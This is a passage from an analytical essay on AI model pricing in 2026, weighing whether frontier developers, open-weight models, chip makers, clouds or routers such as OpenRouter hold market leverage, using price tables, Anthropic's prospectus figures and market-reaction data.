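| Anthropic's Fable | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 | −20% |

Each row compares the versions on sale at the time, so the November models are also better. The cuts were deepest for the cheaper models, where open-weight models are the closest substitutes. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, points to a chart OpenAI published with the July cut, which plots each model's quality against its cost per task. At its old price, Luna would have offered a worse trade-off between the two than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

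At the top of the market, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced a more capable model in September at twice Sol's launch price for input. Anthropic kept Fable's base price for version 5.1 that month and lowered it only with version 5.2, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. Frontier developers also put pressure on each other. In July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which came close to Fable 5's performance at half the price. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* describes the release as a response to both Sol and Chinese competitors.

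The average price businesses pay has fallen too, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in early September, a 41% drop, according to Ramp. But an average can fall without any seller cutting its price. A company that splits its tokens evenly between a $10 model and a $1 model pays $5.50 on average. If it cuts the expensive model's share to a fifth, its average falls to $2.80.

The average price on Vercel's aggregator fell by 13.6% in July, but it would have stayed about the same if customers had kept June's mix of models. Kharazian told Roytburg that Ramp's decline reflects both price cuts and customers switching to cheaper models. Many of those customers stayed with the same developers and chose models such as OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet, and Ramp found that open-weight models were not causing the trend. Open-weight models may affect prices mostly because customers could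 switch to them.

The decline is also fairly recent. YipitData, a market research firm, found that average prices had fallen by only 6% in the first part of 2026, and that large companies buying through cloud providers were moving towards high-end models. Tunguz cites the 41% fall in prices alongside a 50% rise in token use, but the two can't be combined to infer that spending fell by about 11%, because the price fall dates from March and the rise in use from July. On Vercel's aggregator, spending rose by 37% in July alone.

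### Lower costs or less power?

The main objection to all this evidence is that a developer whose costs fall can charge less and still earn the same margin. Even a monopolist normally lowers its price when its costs fall. OpenAI says it was passing on efficiency gains when it cut Luna's price.

Economists measure pricing power with the Lerner index, the share of the price left after marginal cost. Luna's output price fell from $6 to $1.20. If OpenAI's marginal cost fell from $3 to $0.60, its margin stayed at 50% and it lost no pricing power. If its cost fell only from $1.50 to $1.05, its margin dropped from 75% to 12.5%. OpenAI has not published its actual costs.

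OpenAI has published some of its efficiency gains. Improvements to low-level software cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20%, and experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If those gains are separate, together they save about 30%, far less than the 80% cut to Luna's price. OpenAI also credits years of earlier work, so the list is probably incomplete. But the gains also applied to Sol, and Sol's price didn't change that day. It's plausible that lower costs let OpenAI afford the price cut and that competition from DeepSeek led it to choose Luna. Sol got its own cut three weeks later, which AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes as promotional.

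Du attributes essentially all of the long-run decline in prices to better software and model design, and almost none to cheaper chips. But Du reached this result by crediting efficiency with whatever part of the decline chip prices could not explain. Without data on developers' serving costs, a fall in profit margins would look the same as a gain in efficiency.

To separate the two, we would need the cost of serving a given model over time and what customers paid for it after discounts. The closest public figures cover whole companies. Dubach cites press reports that OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to about 33% in 2025. The drop fits a loss of pricing power, but it could also come from serving more free users, and it predates the 2026 cuts.

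Outsiders could estimate the cost of running a closed model from what hosts charge for an open-weight model of similar size. If the open-weight model's price fell by 30% while the closed model's fell by 80%, lower costs probably wouldn't explain the whole difference. Outsiders could also check whether closed models get cheaper in the weeks after a strong open-weight release. Du writes that every major open-weight release has this effect, but the paper's statistical test only shows that price trends changed around May 2024. DeepSeek released a very cheap model that month, and OpenAI released the more efficient GPT-4o, so the test can't be used to separate the effect of competition from that of lower costs.

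The most direct evidence would be how many customers leave when a price goes up. For a seller that sets its price to maximize profit, the Lerner index (its margin as a share of price) equals one divided by the percentage of sales it loses when it raises its price by 1%. A seller that would lose 5% of its sales therefore has a 20% margin, while one that would lose 1.25% has an 80% margin. Nobody has published this sales loss for a frontier model, but Kharazian's comparison of the two largest developers is a rough substitute. In early September, businesses paid an average of 90 cents per million tokens to Anthropic and 48 cents to OpenAI. Anthropic's average had stayed near or above 90 cents since June. Kharazian concluded that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power", but that its edge was "wearing down" as OpenAI won a growing share of tokens on price.

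## The case that frontier developers keep their leverage

Anthropic's average price held up over the summer. People who expect frontier developers to keep their leverage say this is because some buyers want the best model available and will pay several times the price of a good one. Developers can also sell finished products directly to those buyers, and they decide when to release their best models and to whom.

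### Paying for the last increment of ability

Nathan Lambert, who has trained open-weight models at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in a 2026 essay in his newsletter, Interconnects, that coding agents have created the first large market in which customers will keep paying a substantial premium for a smarter model. He wrote that people who depend on these agents will "always pay more for the best rather than settle for good enough". Lambert would pay $2,000 a month for today's tools.

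A $2,000-a-month tool may be less extravagant than it sounds. If a programmer costs an employer $15,000 a month (an invented figure), the tool pays for itself once it makes the programmer about 13% more productive than a free tool would.

Long tasks also magnify small differences between models. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of jobs, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish only 13%. Real agents can catch some of their own mistakes, so the effect is smaller in practice. But two models that look almost interchangeable on short questions can still be worth very different amounts to someone with long jobs.

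Big companies may also not care much about the price. According to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026), half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and in the third quarter of 2026 these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it. Doubling Anthropic's prices would barely change their costs, although the managers who scrapped token leaderboards in May were evidently concerned about spending.

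Some of the best evidence comes from OpenRouter, where customers can easily switch models. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, cites a study of its traffic between May and September 2025. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens, at an average price of $1.86 per million. Open models averaged $0.23 and reached about 90% of closed models' performance. Taboga thinks customers were paying for reliability and integration, and to avoid migration costs. But because switching on OpenRouter is easy, it seems likelier that many of them wanted the better performance.

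Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of January 2026 to 23% in one week of July. Their traffic almost tripled in those six months, but total traffic grew nearly eightfold. At 2025 average prices, that 23% of tokens would still account for about 71% of spending.

### Direct products and selective release

A router can only choose among models that someone sells through an application programming interface (API), the connection that lets other companies' software use a model. A programmer who works in Claude Code deals with Anthropic's product directly. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Claude Code's annualized revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) at over $2.5 billion in February 2026, less than a year after its launch. That was roughly 18% of Anthropic's $14 billion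 total at the time.

PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, a note for investors, argues that customers have built Claude Code so deeply into their systems for testing and releasing software that they won't leave it for a competitor's better model. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks halves in six to twelve months, while switching costs last. Taboga lists some of what a customer would have to rebuild, including access permissions, links to other software and tests tuned to one model's behavior. As a counterexample, he cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

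Developers can go further and keep a model out of the API. Lambert expects them to delay API releases of their best models because they have too few chips to serve everyone, earn higher margins elsewhere and want to make copying harder. Suppose a developer reserved a new model for its own coding agent for three months. A competing application such as Cursor could not offer it at any price, and no router could compare it with cheaper models. But the developer would lose three months of API sales, and some customers would go to another frontier developer selling an equally good model. Holding a model back therefore requires a lead over other frontier developers as well as over open-weight models.

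Anthropic already offers one model, Mythos 5.2, only to organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research that apply for it. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 without some of the safeguards. Restricting a model evidently doesn't have to hurt the business. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* credits Anthropic's growth in the first half of 2026 partly to an earlier Mythos model, which found more than 10,000 previously unknown software flaws.

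Developers worry that competitors will copy their models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it used such data to train its Kimi K3 model.

Taboga argues that distillation works less well on long tasks. If a copy has a probability ε of departing from the original's behavior at each step, the chance that it departs at least once in T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^T. With ε at 1%, that is about 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100. The copy has learned only from situations that the original got into, so it may be unable to recover from its own mistakes. But a competitor can then train the copy by trial and error, which would teach it to recover from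 some of them. Taboga considers it an open question how long developers' data will protect them.

Frontier developers also have incomplete control over how customers use their models. Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or around $2 billion, came from customers who were breaking its rules. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation.

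### Lambert's two markets

Lambert predicts that closed and open models will serve increasingly separate markets. He expects a few developers of closed models to sell integrated products for the most demanding knowledge work, much as a few companies dominate cloud computing. These developers can design the model together with its software and hardware, whereas an open model has to work on many companies' systems.

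In the open market, different companies will supply the model, the customization and the hosting, and competition at each layer will push prices down to commodity levels. A typical customer will find a model that is good enough for one task, set it up, and leave it alone because replacing it is a nuisance. Bridgewater's custom model for sorting financial documents is a good example. Lambert expects this market to be worth more in total than OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but with the money spread across many companies.

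This argument supports much of the case that developers are losing their leverage. Lambert calls the decay of the frontier developers' API businesses "inevitable", and API customers are the ones who can use routers. Developers would keep their pricing power at the top of the market but lose much of it elsewhere.

Lambert's prediction depends on the best closed models continuing to improve in ways customers will pay for. If they stop getting smarter in useful ways, he thinks developers will make them faster or more efficient instead. He also expects open-weight developers to eventually stop competing at the frontier, either because they can't afford the research or because their customers want something cheaper and narrower. At least one of them, Moonshot, was still competing there in July 2026, when Kimi K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's general index. Lambert's forecast covers five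 to ten years, and he says chip shortages and investors' subsidies distort the market for now, so we can't judge it from a single year's figures.

### Anthropic's accounts

The best public test of developers' pricing power is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of the year. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026), about 80% of this came from businesses that pay by usage, and serving customers cost $2.4 billion.

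Anthropic therefore spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving its models, an average margin of 85%. That is far above OpenAI's reported 33% in 2025, though free users lower OpenAI's figure. If Anthropic also earned 85% on each additional sale and had set its prices to maximize profit, raising them 1% would reduce its sales by only about 1.2%.

The true margin on an additional sale is probably lower. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which charge fees. Those fees may be part of the $3.17 billion that *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) lists under sales, marketing and partnerships. If that whole sum rose in proportion to sales, the margin would be about 66%. Extra computing also costs more than average. In the third quarter, Anthropic had to rent $5 billion of computing on short-term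 contracts, at significantly higher prices than under its multi-year deals.

The $2.4 billion also leaves out most of Anthropic's computing. Franzen puts total spending on computing and infrastructure at $8.95 billion for the half, so some $6.5 billion went to other uses, presumably mostly training and research. (Herrera and Kahn give $9.7 billion for research computing alone. That is more than the whole computing bill, so it probably includes other research costs, such as salaries.)

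Anthropic also says it makes more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing. This fits the second quarter. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, calculates that computing cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue that quarter, which works out to $2.08 of revenue per dollar of computing. For the first half, the figure would be $1.82 if all computing is counted, or nearly seven dollars if only serving costs are. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar it earned.

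| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on previous quarter | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Computing cost per dollar of revenue | 72 cents | 48 cents | at least 49 cents |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.67 billion | +$0.97 billion | −$0.57 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin excludes stock-based pay and charitable donations. The computing costs for the first and third quarters are estimates based on the half-year figures and on computing's share of nine-month expenses, which was more than half according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

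A developer can therefore charge far more than it costs to serve its customers and still make little or no profit, because it has to keep paying for the next model. More than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). This is partly because Anthropic's revenue has grown very fast and customers tend to move to a new version when it costs about the same. But the figure also fits Lambert's view that customers pay for the newest abilities. If he is right, Anthropic has to offer new abilities about twice a year to keep charging a premium, and a developer that stopped training new models to save money could lose its pricing power within months.

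### How easily customers can leave

Anthropic warns in the prospectus that it may have to lower its token prices. It also says that many customers have made no long-term commitment and can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, while its own contracts for computing run for years. It has been trying to move businesses onto multi-year contracts with minimum spending by offering discounts. By June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than one quarter's revenue.

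Customers who could leave Anthropic have mostly been spending more. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. More than 1,900 customers had each spent at least $1 million over the previous twelve months. But a customer can spend more with Anthropic while sending a growing share of its work elsewhere. The five largest customers also account for about a quarter of revenue, so each of them can probably bargain hard.

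There are already signs of pressure on prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic told investors that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is only about 3% of revenue, but without the reduction the adjusted margin would have been about 18% instead of 15%, close to the second quarter's 19%, if customers had still bought as much at the higher prices. Nolan attributes the lower margin mostly to expensive short-term computing, but the computing costs and the lower prices probably both contributed.

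At a 15% margin, a further price cut of 15% would eliminate the adjusted profit unless usage rose or costs fell. Anthropic presumably expected one or the other when it cut Fable's list price in November.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slower third quarter on a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its competitors'. Users disliked several versions of Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions Fable's data retention rule. If the rule contributed to the slowdown, Anthropic lost sales by keeping control over use, even though it never had to lower a price because of it. His account also suggests that the immediate threat to a frontier developer comes from other frontier developers.

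Investors still valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it went public on November 19. The shares sold for $83, above the expected range of $70–78 (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). Sacra estimates that annualized revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October, which makes the valuation nearly 19 times revenue. Investors must expect large profits for years. Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald thought the price was too high, citing "the many unknowns surrounding moats" (lasting protection from competitors).

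### How investors reacted to two Chinese models

If open-weight models destroy frontier developers' leverage, investors should value those developers less when a strong open-weight model appears. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared share prices around two such releases. DeepSeek R1 came out on January 20, 2025, but markets reacted late, so he measured price changes from the close on January 24 to the close on January 27. For Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, 2026, he used July 15 to July 17. Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares, so for them he used futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges.

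| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |

The overall market fell by about the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. DeepSeek had reported very low training costs, and Taboga thinks investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips. Kimi K3's release gave them no such reason to expect lower demand for chips. The model cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and it used so many tokens that running Artificial Analysis's tests on it cost only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also about half as fast as Sol. Investors had found another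 supplier of near-frontier models, and the companies that lost the most were two smaller Chinese developers selling similar models.

Taboga's explanation is that customers buy a whole service, including the software around the model, enough computing capacity to run it, security guarantees and someone to hold responsible when it fails. Publishing a model's weights doesn't give competitors any of that. Moonshot itself had to pause new subscriptions within days because it didn't have enough computing capacity. Alibaba also develops open-weight models, but it has a cloud business and many other products, and its shares hardly moved.

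The figures are rough. Taboga did not adjust the returns for movements in the overall market. Both periods, one trading day in January and two in July, were during earnings seasons, and the July period also overlapped with a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The futures may also have been a poor measure of Anthropic's and OpenAI's value, since few people may have been trading them. Taboga presents the results as descriptive and doesn't claim that the releases caused the returns.

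The study is also difficult to use as evidence that frontier developers are safe. DeepSeek R1 was both strong and very cheap, but there are no market prices for Anthropic or OpenAI from that week. By the time such prices existed, the new competitor was Kimi K3, which wasn't especially cheap. We therefore don't yet know how investors would value a frontier developer on the day an open-weight model matched its best work at a tenth of the price.

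## The case that other layers gain the leverage

If an open-weight model matched the best closed model at a tenth of the price, customers might not keep all the savings. They would still need chips to run the model, a hosting company to operate the chips and an application to work in. A company that controlled any of these could try to raise its price.

### Why profit moves to whatever is scarce

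A model and the chips that run it are complements, meaning that people use them together, like printers and ink. Suppose a job is worth $10 to a buyer. If the only suitable model costs $6, the seller of computing can charge at most $4. If competition pushes the model's price down to $1, the seller can charge up to $9.

Companies that sell computing gain leverage only if computing is scarce. If ten companies sell equally good computing, they will undercut each other too, and the buyer will keep most of the savings. The money that model developers lose therefore goes either to customers or to whichever neighboring layer has the fewest good substitutes.

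A company with a scarce product can profit by giving away a complement, or funding others who do, because it can earn the money back on its own product. Cheap models also make more jobs worth doing, so a chip maker may sell more chips even if it never raises its prices.

### Nvidia's spending on open models

Nvidia is in a good position to do this. Its share of the market for running models was 74% in June 2026, up from 66% a year earlier, according to The Daily Upside, which cites The Information. Nvidia also publishes the Nemotron series of open-weight models.

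Open-weight models spread Nvidia's sales across more customers. The clouds and frontier developers buy enormous amounts of computing, and they have alternatives to Nvidia. Anthropic, for example, uses chips from both Amazon and Google. Hosts of open-weight models, such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, are much smaller, and Nvidia presents them as a growing source of demand. Tunguz calls open weights Nvidia's "structural defense against its own cloud customers".

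The size of Nvidia's investment in open models is less certain than news reports suggest. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reports that a financial filing showed plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years, and that executives confirmed this to WIRED. But the matching figure in Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results*, from November 2025, is $26.0 billion of multi-year contracts for cloud services. Nvidia says there that the contracts support research and development and its cloud service, DGX Cloud, and doesn't mention open models. AI Productivity's *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* also traces the number to these contracts.

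The $26 billion probably came from that source, which would make it the amount Nvidia agreed to pay for several kinds of rented computing. Open models will use some of that computing, but Nvidia has not published how much.

Nvidia could afford the full $26 billion anyway. Its gross margin was 73% in the quarter that the November document covers, so it would need about $35 billion of extra sales to earn that back. According to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*, its revenue in one recent quarter was $96.2 billion.

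Nvidia's acquisitions are easier to confirm. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, announced a $12.93 billion deal for the website where developers share more than 3 million models. Nvidia is also paying $6 billion to license the system that the start-up Poolside uses to build its open models, and hiring 109 Poolside employees, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software* adds that Nvidia will invest another $1 billion in Poolside.

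Nvidia may have motives besides making models cheap. Turing Post quotes Bryan Catanzaro, who leads some of its research, as saying that Nvidia needs Nemotron mainly so that it can "continue to exist as a company". To design good chips, Nvidia has to know how developers train and run models, and its customers won't share all their secrets. That is a good reason to train models, but it doesn't explain why Nvidia gives them away or buys Hugging Face. Catanzaro came closer to the complement argument when he said, according to Asianet Newsable, that it was in Nvidia's interest "to help the ecosystem develop".

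### Clouds and Anthropic's $475 billion

Cloud providers can profit from whichever developer does best, since they rent computing to many of them. Some also train their own models while selling a rival's. Google and Microsoft both offer Claude, though Microsoft began only after the period that Demirer and colleagues studied. If customers leave Google's Gemini for Claude, Google loses sales of its own model but can still earn marketplace fees and the rent Anthropic pays for computing.

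Anthropic has committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, according to Herrera and Kahn. At least $389.9 billion of that will go to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Leases on chips could bring the total to $750 billion. Anthropic must pay much of the $475 billion even if it doesn't use the computing. The $475 billion equals about seven years of sales at Anthropic's third-quarter pace, and 44 times what customers had committed to buy from the company by June.

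These commitments would weaken Anthropic's bargaining position with customers if demand slowed. Suppose a task needs 40 cents of computing and a customer offers 30 cents. A developer that rents computing as needed would refuse, but one that has to pay for idle chips anyway would accept, because those chips would otherwise earn nothing. If several developers had idle chips at once, prices could fall well below the full cost of computing.

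While computing is scarce, the same contracts are an advantage. Poolside told its investors that, besides money, it was short of "physical data center space and contracted compute." Anthropic has secured a great deal of both, but it still didn't have enough in the third quarter and had to pay high short-term prices.

Anthropic had the most bargaining power with cloud providers before it signed with them, when it could take its business elsewhere. But the providers now have reasons not to push it too hard. A provider that built data centers for Anthropic would have trouble filling them if Anthropic failed, and Amazon has invested $8 billion in the company.

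Some of the contracts are also less binding than others. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes one in SpaceX's prospectus under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could leave after paying about $3.75 billion more. SpaceX, which trains models that compete with Claude, could also end the contract.

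Developers of open-weight models can also limit what cloud providers gain. According to Tunguz, the license for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, requires any host with more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months to pass a security review by Z.ai before selling the model. Terms like these let a developer publish its weights while keeping some control over the companies best able to profit from them.

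### Applications choose the default

The company that owns an application usually decides which model its users get. Tunguz reports that Salesforce, which makes widely used software for managing customers, has made Claude the default in its AI agents and in the workplace chat program Slack. A business that wants a different model has to negotiate with Salesforce. A company whose application has many users can therefore ask a developer for discounts in exchange for making its model the default, and can switch to a cheaper model without most users noticing.

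However, developers can refuse to supply an application. After SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes a popular coding application, OpenAI gave notice that it would cut off Cursor's access to its models on November 12, 2026, saying that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. According to Tunguz, OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, and Anthropic gave Cursor more capacity on the same day.

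The dispute shows that a frontier developer can exclude an application, but the application may not be hurt much if another frontier developer wants its business. Cursor would have been in more trouble if Anthropic had also refused to supply it. Anthropic might one day have reason to refuse, since Cursor competes with Claude Code and now belongs to a company that trains its own models.

### What Stripe is paying for

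The best evidence that routers are valuable is the price of OpenRouter. Investors valued it at $1.3 billion in May 2026, and in August Stripe agreed to buy it for at least five times as much, according to press reports.

Reports differ on how much Stripe is paying for OpenRouter because neither company has published the price. Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026), a Bloomberg story from August 16, gives more than $7 billion and warns that the final price could change. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported talks at about $10 billion. On August 19, the New York Times reported $7.5 billion and Axios reported more than $8 billion, mostly in stock (Dina, *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*, 2026).

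These figures come from unnamed sources who spoke at different stages of the deal. Stripe's shares don't trade publicly, so people can disagree about their value. If Stripe paid $1.5 billion in cash and $6 billion in stock (an invented split), someone who valued the shares 10% higher would put the price at $8.1 billion. Reports can also differ in whether they count payments to founders and staff. The New York Times figure includes $1.5 billion for OpenRouter's founders. For Hugging Face, Channelchek's *Nvidia Just Made Its Second-Biggest Acquisition Ever* separates an $11.9 billion purchase price from up to $1 billion to keep employees.

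Any of these prices is high compared with OpenRouter's revenue. *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal* (Riley, 2026) puts its annualized revenue at nearly $50 million in March, so $7.5 billion is about 150 times revenue. Anthropic went public at nearly 19 times revenue. OpenRouter keeps about 5% of what customers spend, so they were spending about $1 billion a year through it. That spending would have to grow to about $8 billion a year for $7.5 billion to be 19 times revenue.

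This could happen quickly. OpenRouter reports that its token volume has grown at least tenfold every year since it started in 2023. But its fee is a percentage of spending, which grows more slowly than token volume when prices fall or customers choose cheaper models. A router that saves its customers money therefore earns less unless they use more AI.

OpenRouter can see demand across more than 400 models, which developers and hosts cannot. When a customer uses a developer's model less, the developer sees only the drop, but OpenRouter can see which model the customer chose instead. Dina writes that big new models now often appear on OpenRouter first. Routing software is easier to copy than a marketplace where developers want to launch and customers look for new models.

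Router software is easy to copy. Cloudflare, LiteLLM and Ramp all offer routers, and Nvidia has released NeMo Switchyard, an open-source library that sends each of an agent's tasks to a suitable model. Customers can also leave a router about as easily as they can leave a model, because nearly all routers accept requests in the same format. If OpenRouter raised its 5.5% fee to 15%, a customer buying $1 million of credit a year would pay an extra $95,000. Many customers of that size would find it cheaper to deal with a few hosts directly.

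OpenRouter can't sell a closed model without the developer's permission. If Anthropic and OpenAI both withdrew, OpenRouter would lose the models that many customers value most, and those customers could still buy directly from the developers. The developers would lose some sales and a convenient way to reach new customers, so neither has a strong reason to withdraw while OpenRouter charges a small fee. They would have more reason to withdraw if it charged a large one.

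Stripe may not need to make much money from routing. Albergotti (2026), in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, argues that OpenRouter's business could become a commodity and that this is "kind of the point", because Stripe can focus on customer relationships instead of the margin on each request. Stripe earns money when businesses pay each other, and it has already bought Metronome, which handles billing for products that charge by usage. Cheap routing could complement Stripe's payments business, just as cheap models complement Nvidia's chips.

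### Can a router stay neutral?

A router whose owner has other business with developers or hosts could send them extra traffic. OpenRouter says its commitment to treat models equally "doesn't bend to any model, any provider, or any parent company". Stripe doesn't sell a frontier model, so it has less reason to favor some models over others than Google or Microsoft would. But OpenRouter makes deals with developers to offer discounts or test unreleased models, according to Demirer and colleagues. Stripe might also want to please a developer that is a large payments customer.

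Favoritism by OpenRouter would be easier to detect in its choice of host than in its choice of model. OpenRouter publishes its default rule for choosing hosts, and under that rule two equally reliable hosts that charge the same price should each get about half of the requests. If one of them got 55% of 10,000 requests, it would be very unlikely to be chance. The automatic choice of model depends on OpenRouter's own estimates of quality, and a slightly high estimate for a partner's model could look like an honest mistake. Customers can protect themselves by choosing their own list of models and testing the answers, though they lose some of the convenience they are paying for.

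Hugging Face shows that a neutral company may not stay independent. In 2025 it turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia because its founders wanted to keep the platform independent, according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2026). A year later it agreed to sell the whole company to Nvidia. Huang has promised that customers won't have to use Nvidia's chips, but Nvidia could still favor them less obviously, such as by making them the easiest to set up.

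### Where one dollar goes

When a customer spends a dollar on Claude through OpenRouter and Anthropic hosts the model, OpenRouter takes a fee of about 5 cents and Anthropic gets the other 95. Anthropic spent about 55% of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026, including about 15% on serving customers, so roughly 52 of the 95 cents go to computing.

If the customer uses an open-weight model from an independent host, the developer gets nothing. In this example, the host spends 80% of its revenue on computing, an invented figure that suits a business with thin margins.

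| Share of one dollar | Claude, from Anthropic | Open-weight model, from an independent host |
|---|---|---|
| Router's fee | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| Computing to answer requests | 14 cents | 76 cents |
| Other computing, mostly training and research | 38 cents | 0 cents |
| Left for the seller's other costs and profit | 43 cents | 19 cents |

Anthropic's 43 cents did not quite cover its other costs, leaving an operating loss of about 4 cents on each dollar over the half-year. Cloud providers and chip makers share the money spent on computing. If half of Anthropic's 52 cents went to Nvidia for chips (also an invented figure), Nvidia would keep about 19 cents at a 73% margin, nearly four times the router's fee.

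Computing suppliers get a larger share of each dollar when the model is open-weight, but customers spend fewer dollars. The coding assistant's request from earlier cost 15 cents on Fable 5.1 and about 2 cents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. If Fable has the same cost structure as Anthropic as a whole, about 8 of the 15 cents go to computing, with 2 cents for answering the request and 6 cents mostly for training and research. About 1.6 cents of the DeepSeek price goes to computing. If customers switched to DeepSeek, they would have to make more than five times as many requests to keep cloud providers' and chip makers' revenue the same.

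Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a price falls by 1%, token use rises by slightly more than 1%. If use rose by exactly 1% for each 1% price cut, total spending would stay the same, customers would make 7.5 times as many requests, and computing suppliers would gain. But the estimate relies on daily price differences between hosts of the same model, so it partly reflects customers switching hosts. Total demand for AI probably responds less to price, at least in the short run.

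The 6 cents for training and research would be the hardest to replace. If competition meant frontier developers could not afford to train the next model, Nvidia and the cloud providers would have to pay for the training themselves or lose some of their largest customers.

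## How interchangeable models are in practice

Whether customers keep paying for that training depends on how readily they will replace one model with another. People who expect frontier developers to lose their leverage think a cheap model will be good enough for most jobs, while those who expect developers to keep it think enough customers will always want the best model. The third view, that power moves to chips, clouds or applications, is right only if models become interchangeable while one of those stays scarce.

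If models were perfect substitutes, almost no one would buy the expensive ones. Sales and prices are therefore a better test of interchangeability than benchmark scores. Most of the public data come from OpenRouter, where switching between models is about as easy as it can be.

### The puzzle of 2025

In 2025, customers mostly paid for closed models even when open-weight models with similar benchmark scores cost far less. Demirer and colleagues collected prices and token counts from OpenRouter's public pages and compared the prices of 152 models. After adjusting for benchmark score, age, developer and a few features, they found that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed ones.

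Open-weight models had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in both January and December 2025. The paper's introduction puts their share consistently below 30%, although its data include a peak of 45% in August. The share then fell as Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap closed model from xAI, became popular. Its release caused no immediate drop in the use of other models, so it may have brought in new work.

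Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter's traffic from May to September 2025 and estimated revenue by multiplying each model's tokens by its lowest listed price. Closed models had about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue. Open-weight models cost about a sixth as much on average and scored about 90% as well on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. (Taboga's figures for the same platform and months probably come from another version of this study, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.)

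Nagle and Yue then looked for cases where customers used a closed model although an open one was both cheaper and better on the benchmarks. If all those customers had switched, average prices would have fallen by more than 70%, which would have saved about $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. That estimate extrapolates from a platform with just under 1% of the market and assumes that customers would have lost nothing by switching. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers may care about things that benchmarks don't measure, such as trust in a brand, the cost of switching or a reluctance to use foreign models. The $24.8 billion could equally be a rough measure of what those things were worth to customers.

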